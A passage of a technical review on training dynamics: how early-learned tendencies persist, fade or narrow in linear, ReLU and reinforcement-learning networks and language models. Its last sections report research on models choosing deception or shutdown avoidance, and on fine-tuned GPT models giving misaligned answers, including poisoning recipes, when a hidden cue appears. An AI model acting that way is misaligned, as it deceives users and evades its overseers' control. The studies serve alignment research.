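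In the equation for a single mode, τ da/dt = 2a(s − a), the mode's strength a converges to the target strength s from any positive starting value. If later data change s, the mode moves to the new value, although this can take a long time. Suppose a network has learned a mode with s = 1, and new data then present the same inputs with a target strength of zero. The equation becomes τ da/dt = −2a², so 1/a grows by 2 with every τ. The network loses half the mode in 0.5τ and 90 percent in 4.5τ, but takes 49.5τ to reduce it to 1 percent. Learning the mode from 1 to 99 percent took only 4.6τ. A one-matrix network takes 4.6τ both to learn the mode from 1 to 99 percent and to reduce it to 1 percent.

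If the relevant inputs disappear from training altogether, they produce no error, so the mode keeps its full strength as long as training on other inputs doesn't change the same weights. A tendency can therefore last because later training doesn't include the inputs that would test it.

### Blocking one pathway for a while

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, studied lasting effects in a linear network with two parallel pathways, like those of Shi and colleagues. Each pathway had four matrices, and the data were the same eight items with 15 properties. The researchers froze pathway B's weights for 150 epochs (passes through the data) while pathway A kept learning, and the result depended on when the freeze began.

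| Block on pathway B | Final division of the modes |
|---|---|
| Epochs 0 to 150 | A has learned every mode |
| Epochs 400 to 550 | A and B share the four strongest modes equally, and A has learned the rest |
| Epochs 750 to 900 | A and B share every mode equally |

The network as a whole learned the same input-output map each time. The block changed only which pathway produced it.

As in the earlier competition between equal pathways, B stops learning a mode once A has removed the error along it. A needs only a small head start. With two matrices per pathway, the ratio between the pathways' strengths stays constant while both train, so A gains its lead entirely during the block. If the network learns the four living things, every mode starts at 0.001 in both pathways, and B is inactive for the first τ, A's modes grow during that time by the factors calculated earlier. B then ends up with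 about 0.5 percent of the all-living-things mode and 12 percent of the canary-salmon mode. A block of the same length after the modes are complete has no effect, because neither pathway has any error left to learn from.

Kleinman and colleagues varied the depth of the pathways from 2 to 13 matrices and found that a block of fixed length had a larger effect in deeper networks. They found similar effects in networks with tanh and ReLU nonlinearities.

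Another experiment shows that B could still learn. Kleinman and colleagues blocked B for the first 200 epochs and permanently prevented A from learning the second-strongest mode. After the block ended, B learned that mode and no others. The experiment imitates an animal experiment in which researchers covered one eye early in life and damaged a small part of the retina in the other. The covered eye later took over only the part of the visual field that the damaged eye could not see.

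### When later data allow several answers

In other experiments by Kleinman and colleagues, early training changed the input-output map itself. The task was to fill in the missing entries of a 100-by-100 table of rank five, meaning one made up of five modes. A linear network with three matrices and small starting weights tends to find a solution with few modes, so it filled in the missing entries almost perfectly. A one-matrix network did poorly regardless of its earlier training, because each of its weights corresponds to one entry, so training on the known entries doesn't help it predict the missing ones.

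Kleinman and colleagues then trained networks on a different, rank-ten table before switching them to the rank-five table for 30,000 epochs. With 2,000 known entries in each table, switching within about the first 10,000 epochs did no harm. Networks switched later, after learning many modes of the first table, ended with too many modes and filled in the missing entries less accurately. With 4,000 known entries, every network ended with exactly five modes, however long it had trained on the first table.

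Counting free parameters suggests why. A 100-by-100 table of rank r has r(200 − r) free parameters, which is 975 for rank five and 1,900 for rank ten. A network with ten modes can therefore fit almost any 2,000 entries. Once it fits them, no error remains to push the five unnecessary modes toward zero. Ten modes can't fit 4,000 arbitrary entries, so the error persists until the network reaches the correct table.

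The harm occurred only when the first task was more complex than the second. Training first on a table of rank two or five did not hurt later performance on the rank-five table. These experiments therefore give no reason to think that learning a few strong modes early prevents a linear network from learning finer ones. They do show that a network may keep unnecessary detail from earlier training if later data don't contradict it.

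### Blurred images and recovery

Interest in these effects began with nonlinear networks. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) asked whether a temporary deficit early in training can do lasting damage to an artificial network, as poor vision early in life can to an animal. A kitten with one eye covered during a certain period after birth can permanently lose vision in that eye. Researchers call a period when a temporary deficit does lasting damage a critical period.

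In one study, researchers trained an image classifier on blurred versions of small photographs, then on the original photographs for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond about the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final accuracy was much lower, with up to three times as many errors as normal. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30 and had little or no effect late in training. The harm was greater in deeper networks.

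The type of deficit also mattered. Turning the photographs upside down or shuffling their labels early in training did no lasting harm. Replacing the photographs with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns from blurred images that fine detail doesn't exist, but learns nothing about images from noise.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, compared linear and nonlinear networks more directly. In a deep linear network, removing one input could temporarily prevent the network from learning another, but the network eventually reached the best solution. They also fed the two halves of each photograph into separate pathways of a nonlinear network and blurred one half early in training. If the blur lasted long enough, the final layer responded only to the other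 half, even after 180 epochs of normal images. Training the network to reconstruct one source from the other made it much more resilient, which suggests that using the neglected source for another prediction task can counteract the suppression.

Later work found that networks can often recover. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the damage from early training on blurred images. The learning rate in these experiments normally fell by 3 percent per epoch, so after 100 epochs it was only about a twentieth of its original value. Resetting it to the original value when clean images arrived nearly closed the gap in accuracy. When the early deficit was a training set of only 1,000 images rather than blur, the reset closed the gap completely.

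A falling learning rate does not fully explain critical periods, because Achille and colleagues also found them with a constant rate. But a constant rate may still be too low for the network to recover. Pawlak also found that when only some classes of images started out blurred, the network later confused those classes with others, and resetting the learning rate helped less in that case. Overall accuracy could stay high despite these errors.

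In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from random weights of different sizes to test how much of a network's starting state survives training. With stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate, all the networks fitted more than 99.5 percent of the training data, but their accuracy on new images ranged from 58.6 to 85.0 percent, depending on the size of the starting weights. Extending training to 5,000 epochs barely changed this. The range was about 4 percentage points with Adam and Muon, and zero with a standard recipe that used a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images.

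Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, gives the simplest explanation of how training can erase the past. If the learning rate at step k is η_k and the strength of the decay is λ, a weight that the data no longer support shrinks by a factor of about

e^(−T), where T = λ Σ η_k.

At T = 5, less than 1 percent of the weight remains. Das and colleagues found that sums like T track forgetting better than the number of epochs does. They studied random starting weights, not behavior learned early in training, but the same process should weaken any learned pattern that later data don't support.

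### When one cue is enough

Early learning can also suppress later learning when all the data are available from the start. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) called this effect "gradient starvation", introducing the term. Suppose every example of a class has one informative feature and only some have a second. The network learns the common feature first and then classifies nearly all the examples correctly, so those examples provide little signal for learning the rarer feature. In one experiment, the researchers brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats, and the network learned to classify them by brightness alone.

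The cross-entropy measure of error makes this easy to calculate. With two classes, let m be the network's score in favor of the correct class. The example's push on the weights is then proportional to

1/(1 + e^m).

With logistic loss, the gradient from an example with margin m is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m). This factor is 0.5 at m = 0, where the network gives both classes equal probability. If an easy feature raises m to 5, the factor falls to 0.0067, so the training signal for any other feature in the example becomes about 75 times weaker. The modes of the linear theory don't suppress each other this way, because each accounts for a separate part of the squared error.

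*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that this suppression can be permanent. The theorem covers a very wide network in the lazy regime, trained with weight decay on two classes, with two features that overlap slightly across examples. Strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's response to the weaker one at the end of training, so more training would not correct it. The paper proposes replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared size of the outputs, which prevents the suppression in the theory. In a small experiment with two curved clusters of points, a ReLU network trained with this penalty learned a curved boundary instead of a straight one that ran very close to the data.

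*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* tested how complete the suppression can be. Each training image combined a handwritten zero with a car, or a handwritten one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Randomly swapping the digits between test images reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while swapping the vehicles had essentially no effect. On artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it was less accurate than the complex ones. Training several networks and combining their answers did not solve the problem.

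Whether an easier feature suppresses a harder one depends on how much error the easier one leaves. In the earlier experiments with artificial clusters, a straight boundary misclassified some points, and training with Adam produced a curved one. In *Gradient Starvation*, a straight boundary classified every point correctly, and switching to Adam made no difference. A general tendency could suppress more specific behavior in the same way only if it solved the training tasks nearly as well as the specific behavior does.

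### Overfitting to early experience

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train repeatedly on stored experience, which is another way early learning can have lasting effects. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines "primacy bias" as the tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning.

Sampling at random from stored experience favors early experience. Suppose an agent stores one experience at each step and then trains on a random sample of everything stored so far. After a million steps, an experience from step 1,000 will have been used for training about ten times as often, on average, as one from step 500,000, because it has been in storage longer and there were fewer experiences to sample from at the start.

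To test an extreme case, Nikishin and colleagues let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 experiences and then updated its networks on them 100,000 times. The agent still performed poorly after almost a million further steps of normal training. In a less extreme case, they trained an agent with nine updates per step, and it also failed. A new agent with random weights learned quickly when given the failed agent's stored experience.

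The failed agent had therefore collected enough useful data but could not learn from it. The problem was different in the earlier example of learning from reward, where the general action kept the network from trying better actions. The two problems can reinforce each other, since an agent that performs badly tends to collect worse data.

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset the last layers of the networks to new random weights while keeping all the stored experience. For small networks, they reset every layer. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps, and in many tasks it then exceeded its previous level. The table averages the middle half of the runs, which limits the influence of extreme results.

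| Algorithm and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots from images | 569 | 762 |

Resets gave no major benefit in tasks where the original agent already learned reliably. Deleting the stored experience as well as resetting the weights was harmful, so the improvement from resets came from learning again from the same experience with reset weights.

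### Losing the ability to learn

Loss of plasticity, in which long training makes a network slower to learn anything new, is a more general problem than primacy bias, which concerns what the network learned early. It can occur whatever the network learned first. It also differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old knowledge. Resetting layers can help with both primacy bias and loss of plasticity, so a successful reset does not identify which of the two was the cause.

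Deep linear networks seem to keep their ability to learn new tasks. Lewandowski, Schuurmans and Machado (2024), in *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features*, proved that deep linear networks with diagonal matrices can keep learning new tasks under the same conditions that let them learn a single one. They also trained ordinary deep linear networks on handwritten digits and randomly changed the labels every 100 epochs. Networks with up to 16 layers kept learning each new set of labels. ReLU networks learned the first few sets much faster but eventually did worse than the linear networks. The linear theory therefore cannot explain why early training can make later learning harder.

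Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for plasticity loss in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the weights that encode tokens. They trained the models on eight languages in turn, five billion tokens at a time, and repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they tested how quickly a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese.

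Practice with other languages at first helped the models learn Vietnamese, but in every model the trend eventually reversed. The reversal came later in larger models. If P is the number of parameters, the fitted number of five-billion-token blocks before it occurs is

1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83.

Doubling a model's size therefore delays the reversal by a factor of only about 1.8. For a one-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts a reversal after about 1.8 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this is consistent with separate evidence that such models become harder to fine-tune after more than two trillion tokens, although that evidence comes from a different kind of training.

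Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages, so the loss does not require abrupt changes of task. The effects were small, typically about a percent, and the cause remains unclear. Inactive units, large weights and unhelpful attention patterns often accompanied the decline, but none explained it in every model. Loss of plasticity could make early behavior last longer by slowing all later changes, but it would not explain why a model would keep broad behavior in particular.

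### Do pretrained tendencies survive later training?

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large collection of text, then adjust its behavior in post-training with examples, preferences or rewards. Several studies find that tendencies from pretraining remain after post-training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reviews two studies from 2025 in which behavior from pretraining was harder to remove in post-training than the reverse. It also describes a theory that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers favors solutions close to the original model, which would help preserve the effects of pretraining.

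In a controlled test reported in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens and varied what the text said about AI systems. The models then answered questions by choosing between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1 percent of the text, reduced this to 9 percent.

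All the models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. This is good evidence that a tendency from pretraining can outlast post-training, although the models chose between two written options and were not tested on a long task.

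The same experiment also shows that what is learned early does not always persist. Training on documents about badly behaved AI systems raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 percent before post-training. After post-training, the model trained on those documents was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

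Evidence on other properties is also mixed. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) finds that groups of problematic words in a model's output weights largely survive reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it examines the structure of the weights, not the model's behavior. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that post-training consistently makes models' behavior less like people's. The average change is small, but it grew from one generation of the Qwen models to the next.

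*The Magic Correlations* (2026) tests whether the text mixtures that give a model well-calibrated confidence after pretraining still do so after supervised fine-tuning. For common-sense questions, the correlation between the two stages was 0.73 in a model with 240 million parameters and 0.54 in one with a billion. For questions about whether one sentence follows from another, it was about −0.4 in both models, which the paper presents as a reversal. But each correlation rests on only nine mixtures, so only the 0.73 is statistically reliable by the usual standard, which requires a correlation above about 0.67 in size.

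None of these comparisons between pretraining and post-training isolates the effect of learning something early. Pretraining usually involves far more text and computation than post-training, so its effects could last because there is more of it rather than because it comes first. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) instead examines whether the text used in the last part of pretraining changes how much later training on harmless data weakens a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

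Tice and colleagues ran the closest test of timing. When they added the documents about well-behaved AI systems only during the last 10 percent of training before post-training, the model still gained most of the benefit. If early learning had a strong advantage of its own, leaving these documents out of the first 90 percent should have removed much of the effect.

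## Do early broad tendencies later give way to context-specific behavior?

In a deep linear network, early broad tendencies give way to context-specific behavior if training lasts long enough and the data include contexts where the broad tendency is wrong. Later modes cancel the broad mode in those contexts without erasing it. Weight decay can remove the weak modes that make these corrections, leaving the broad tendency in place. In language models, further training can remove a tendency on ordinary questions but leave it in contexts that resemble the data that caused it.

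### How later modes correct a broad one

Each prediction is a sum of contributions from the modes, as in the flying-salmon example from Saxe and colleagues. For "oaks move", the all-living-things mode eventually contributes +0.5 and the animal-plant mode −0.5, so the final prediction is 0.

The broad mode is therefore still present in the trained network. Deleting the animal-plant mode from the finished weights would make the network predict again, at a strength of 0.5, that oaks move. An unusual input could have the same effect. If all four input units are active at ¼, as they might be for a living thing that could be any of the four, the contrasts between items contribute nothing and the network outputs the average, which is 1 for grow, ½ for move and ¼ for fly. A new item with its own input unit would produce almost no output, because training never changed that unit's weights. The network's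 behavior in a new context depends on which modes the input activates.

The broad mode remains in the final map because the data support it, so its presence there does not show that early learning had a lasting effect. A one-matrix network trained on the same table learns all its modes at the same pace, yet it ends with the same map.

### When the corrections do not arrive

Training can stop before the correcting modes have grown. In the four-item example, a network trained only until 1.8τ predicts that oaks move with a strength of 0.31. If training continues to 4τ, the prediction falls below 0.001.

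The data may also fail to separate the contexts. If two contexts produce the same input, the network can only learn the average of what they require. If the context that needs a correction never appears, no error drives the correction. When a network learns from reward, the broad tendency can itself cause this problem, as when the general action kept the network from trying the specialist actions.

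### How weight decay removes weak modes

Weight decay can prevent corrections even when the data call for them and training continues indefinitely. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, worked out the effect for a two-matrix linear network. They minimize half the squared error plus λ/2 times the sum of all the squared weights, where λ sets the strength of the decay. If the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, a mode with strengths c and d in the two matrices follows

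τ dc/dt = d(s − cd) − λc and τ dd/dt = c(s − cd) − λd.

Without weight decay, the difference c² − d² stays constant. With it, the difference shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt/τ), so the layers become balanced whatever their starting weights. Once c = d, the learned strength a = cd follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − λ − a).

This is the earlier equation with s − λ in place of s. If s is larger than λ, the mode settles at s − λ. Otherwise the right-hand side is negative for every positive a, and the mode shrinks to zero.

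The threshold exists because a small mode's growth and its decay are both proportional to its current size, so the larger of the two rates wins from the start. In a one-matrix network, the data push a mode with a force that does not depend on its size. The mode then settles at s/(1 + λ), which is never zero. With λ = 1.2, the four living things give these final strengths:

| Mode | s | Two matrices | One matrix |
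|---|---|---|---|
| all living things | 2.65 | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| animal against plant | 1.73 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| canary against salmon, oak against rose | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |

The two-matrix network never learns to distinguish a canary from a salmon, so its prediction for flying stays at 0.21 for both. The one-matrix network underestimates every property but distinguishes all the items, and its prediction for flying is 0.45 for the canary and 0 for the salmon.

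Rare patterns are especially vulnerable. Return to the case in which each task has its own input and outputs and makes up a share p of the examples. The equation becomes

τ da/dt = 2a(ps − λ − pa),

so the mode settles at s − λ/p, or at zero if p is no larger than λ/s. With s = 1 and λ = 0.01, a task that makes up 10 percent of the examples reaches a strength of 0.9 and one that makes up 2 percent reaches 0.5. A task that makes up 1 percent or less disappears. Without weight decay, the network would learn the rare task late but completely.

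*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) derives the same threshold and extends it to deeper networks. In a network with two weight matrices, modes appear one after another as weight decay decreases, strongest first, and each grows smoothly from zero. For modes of strength 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, a decay of 0.4 reduces the first two to 0.55 and 0.15 and removes the third.

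With three or more matrices, modes appear and disappear abruptly, and any amount of weight decay makes zero a stable resting point. In a three-matrix network with a decay of 0.05, their equation implies that a mode with s = 0.3 grows only if its strength in each matrix starts above about 0.17, and otherwise shrinks to zero. A deep network that has already learned a correction can therefore keep it under weight decay that would stop a new network from learning it. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) reaches a related result, that weight decay on every layer of a deep linear network shrinks weak modes hardest.

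The two-matrix case is relevant to language models because their attention layers multiply pairs of weight matrices directly. Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight decay considerably lowered the rank of these products in trained models, and saw signs of this in the published weights of Llama 2. The effect made performance worse on some tasks. They did not test whether the lost patterns were corrections to broader ones. Their theory also doesn't predict which patterns a particular language model will lose, because optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradients, so the usual decay setting of 0.1 can't be compared directly with a singular value.

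### ReLU networks that learn several contexts

Like the exceptions among the cartoon bugs, some context-specific corrections are ones that no linear network can learn, because changing the context shifts its output by the same amount for every item. *Make Haste Slowly* studies a task in which the shift must differ between items. The network receives an item and one of three contexts, and must report some properties that the item has in every context and others that it has in only one.

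The researchers trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on this task, starting from small weights. They found a gated linear network that closely matched the ReLU network's loss and outputs throughout training. The gated network has four pathways. A common pathway is open in every context, which makes it linear, and it learns the average across the dataset. Each of the other three is open in two of the three contexts, and together they learn what remains.

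A small calculation shows how these pathways produce context-specific behavior. Suppose an item has a property only in context 1, and the common pathway gives the same output in every context. (In the actual network, it also receives the context as an input.) The common pathway then learns the average, ⅓.

| Pathway | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Closed in context 1 | 0 | −⅔ | −⅔ |
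| Closed in context 2 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| Closed in context 3 | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The behavior is fully specific to context 1, even though no single pathway is. Each later pathway introduces errors in one context, which the other pathways cancel. In this example, if a new context opened or closed all three later pathways, their contributions would sum to zero and the output would return to the network's early broad answer, the average of ⅓.

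Neuroscientists call units that respond to combinations of items and contexts mixed-selective. The ReLU network had no hidden units that served only one context, because mixed-selective units learn faster. A pathway that is open in two contexts trains on twice as many examples as one reserved for a single context. For the common pathway, the researchers prove that leaving out any input, output or example can only slow its learning. For the later pathways, they simulated the two remaining arrangements. The one with pathways open in two contexts learned faster and matched the ReLU network.

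The preference for shared units grew with the number of contexts. With four or five contexts, each later pathway was open in all contexts but one. In a network with two hidden layers, the first layer did no gating, and the second again had a common pathway and pathways open in two contexts. The common pathway formed around epoch 500 and the others around epoch 12,000. A developer who stopped training between those points would have seen a long plateau and a network that had learned only the average.

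However, networks do not always learn the simple rule first. In another experiment in the same work, the first two inputs formed an exclusive-or problem, and the third input alone also identified the class: it was +Δ for one and −Δ for the other. The ReLU network learned a linear boundary when Δ was above about 0.82. Below that, it learned the more complicated exclusive-or solution because that was faster to learn, even though the third input was still sufficient.

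These results cover networks trained on small, regular tasks without weight decay. The researchers note that a gated linear network explains a ReLU network only if the gated network needs few pathways, and that the right gates can be hard to find.

### When the network learns its own gates

Units that serve a single task can develop when tasks arrive in blocks. This happened in the gated linear network of Sandbrink and colleagues, described earlier. For one mode, let w be what a weight matrix has learned, g its gate, and e the remaining error. Training follows

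τ_w dw/dt = g e and τ_g dg/dt = w·e − (the pull of the penalties).

A matrix changes only to the extent that its gate is open. Right after the task switches, the matrix for the old task increases the error, so its gate closes. The faster the gate closes, the less the matrix changes.

An exact solution shows how much speed matters. If each matrix starts fully specialized, with a specialization of 1, then during a switch it becomes

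√(1 − ½ (τ_g/τ_w)(1 − D²)),

where D is the difference between the two gates, which moves from 1 to −1. The low point comes at D = 0. With the time constants from their main simulation, 0.03 for the gates and 1.3 for the weights, specialization falls only to 0.994. If gates and weights learn equally fast, it falls to 0.71.

Longer blocks helped even when total training time stayed the same. The gates prevent an equally long block on the other task from undoing the extra specialization.

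Sandbrink and colleagues also found that the second matrix of an ordinary two-matrix linear network can come to act as a set of gates. When that matrix learned faster and had similar penalties, hidden units specialized in one task or the other, and it switched between them. The researchers then added a gated layer to a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits under two labeling schemes. After a few switches between schemes, the gated network recovered its accuracy quickly, while the same network without gates had to keep relearning. They describe this as a limited proof of concept.

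The ReLU network mixed contexts within its units and the gated network did not, but the experiments differ in too many ways to identify one cause. The ReLU network was trained on all contexts together, received the context as an input, and had contexts with properties in common. None of this was true of the gated network, whose penalties also made its gates compete. Because its tasks had nothing in common, the gated network had no broad tendency to correct, so its result shows how a network can protect specific behavior but not how it narrows a general one.

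### Do broad tendencies narrow in language models?

The early reliance on overall word frequency, described above, is one broad tendency that gradually, though not completely, gives way to context during pretraining.

The question can also be tested on a more worrying behavior, emergent misalignment. Researchers had proposed several ways to prevent it, including mixing ordinary data into the harmful data and training on ordinary data afterward. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, with and without a cue from the training data. The cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

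| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversations | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversations | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |

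In another experiment, the models learned to add poison to all recipes containing fish or seafood and to no others. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

The results also qualify the earlier finding that training on insecure code causes little broad misbehavior when the data present the code as teaching material. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this for ordinary questions, but when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for GPT-4o.

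The model may acquire a broad tendency that the ordinary conversations cancel only in the contexts they cover. These conversations train the model against harmful answers in normal chat, but they contain few or no chat answers formatted as code, so nothing corrects the tendency there. This fits the linear account, in which a correction extends only as far as the data that produced it. It also fits the range of harmful answers the models gave under the cue. They had learned to poison recipes but gave harmful answers about other subjects too, so the misbehavior had become limited to fewer contexts but not to recipes.

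Alternatively, the models trained on mixtures may never have had a broad tendency to behave badly. They saw good and bad examples together from the start, and could have learned directly to behave badly only in certain contexts. The model trained on insecure code first did have a broad tendency, but later training on conversations removed nearly all of it, even when the cue was present. What remained came from two of the eight test questions. This looks more like the tendency fading than like it staying intact and appearing only with the cue.

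The different amounts of later conversation came from separate training runs, so the results do not show how one model changes. Testing a mixture-trained model with and without the cue at many points in a single run would help distinguish the readings. If the rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions first rose and then fell while the cued rate stayed high, that would indicate a correction. If it never rose, the behavior was probably conditional from the start.

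The source of the training answers also affects which contexts still trigger the behavior. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. Developers use such instructions, called inoculation prompts, to keep bad behavior from becoming the model's default. When another model wrote the training answers, repeating the instruction later produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6 percent of the time. When GPT-4.1 wrote them itself, a setup closer to reinforcement learning, the rate was 11.6 percent, and instructions with a similar or opposite meaning no longer triggered misaligned answers. Training on its own answers did not reliably reduce misalignment in Qwen3-32B.

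Similarity to the training data seems to matter even without a deliberate cue. Zhang and colleagues studied models fine-tuned on narrow bad advice and found that they could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be. Questions whose activity overlapped more with that of the training prompts also shifted in more similar ways. This resembles the linear network's response to a new input, which depends on the modes the input activates.

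Corrections in language models may also be easy to reverse. After controlling for response length, *An Emergent Mirage* found that models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly as the training data changed. Small remaining rates, such as the 0.41 percent above, deserve particular caution. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), misalignment scores can shift substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and they do not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.
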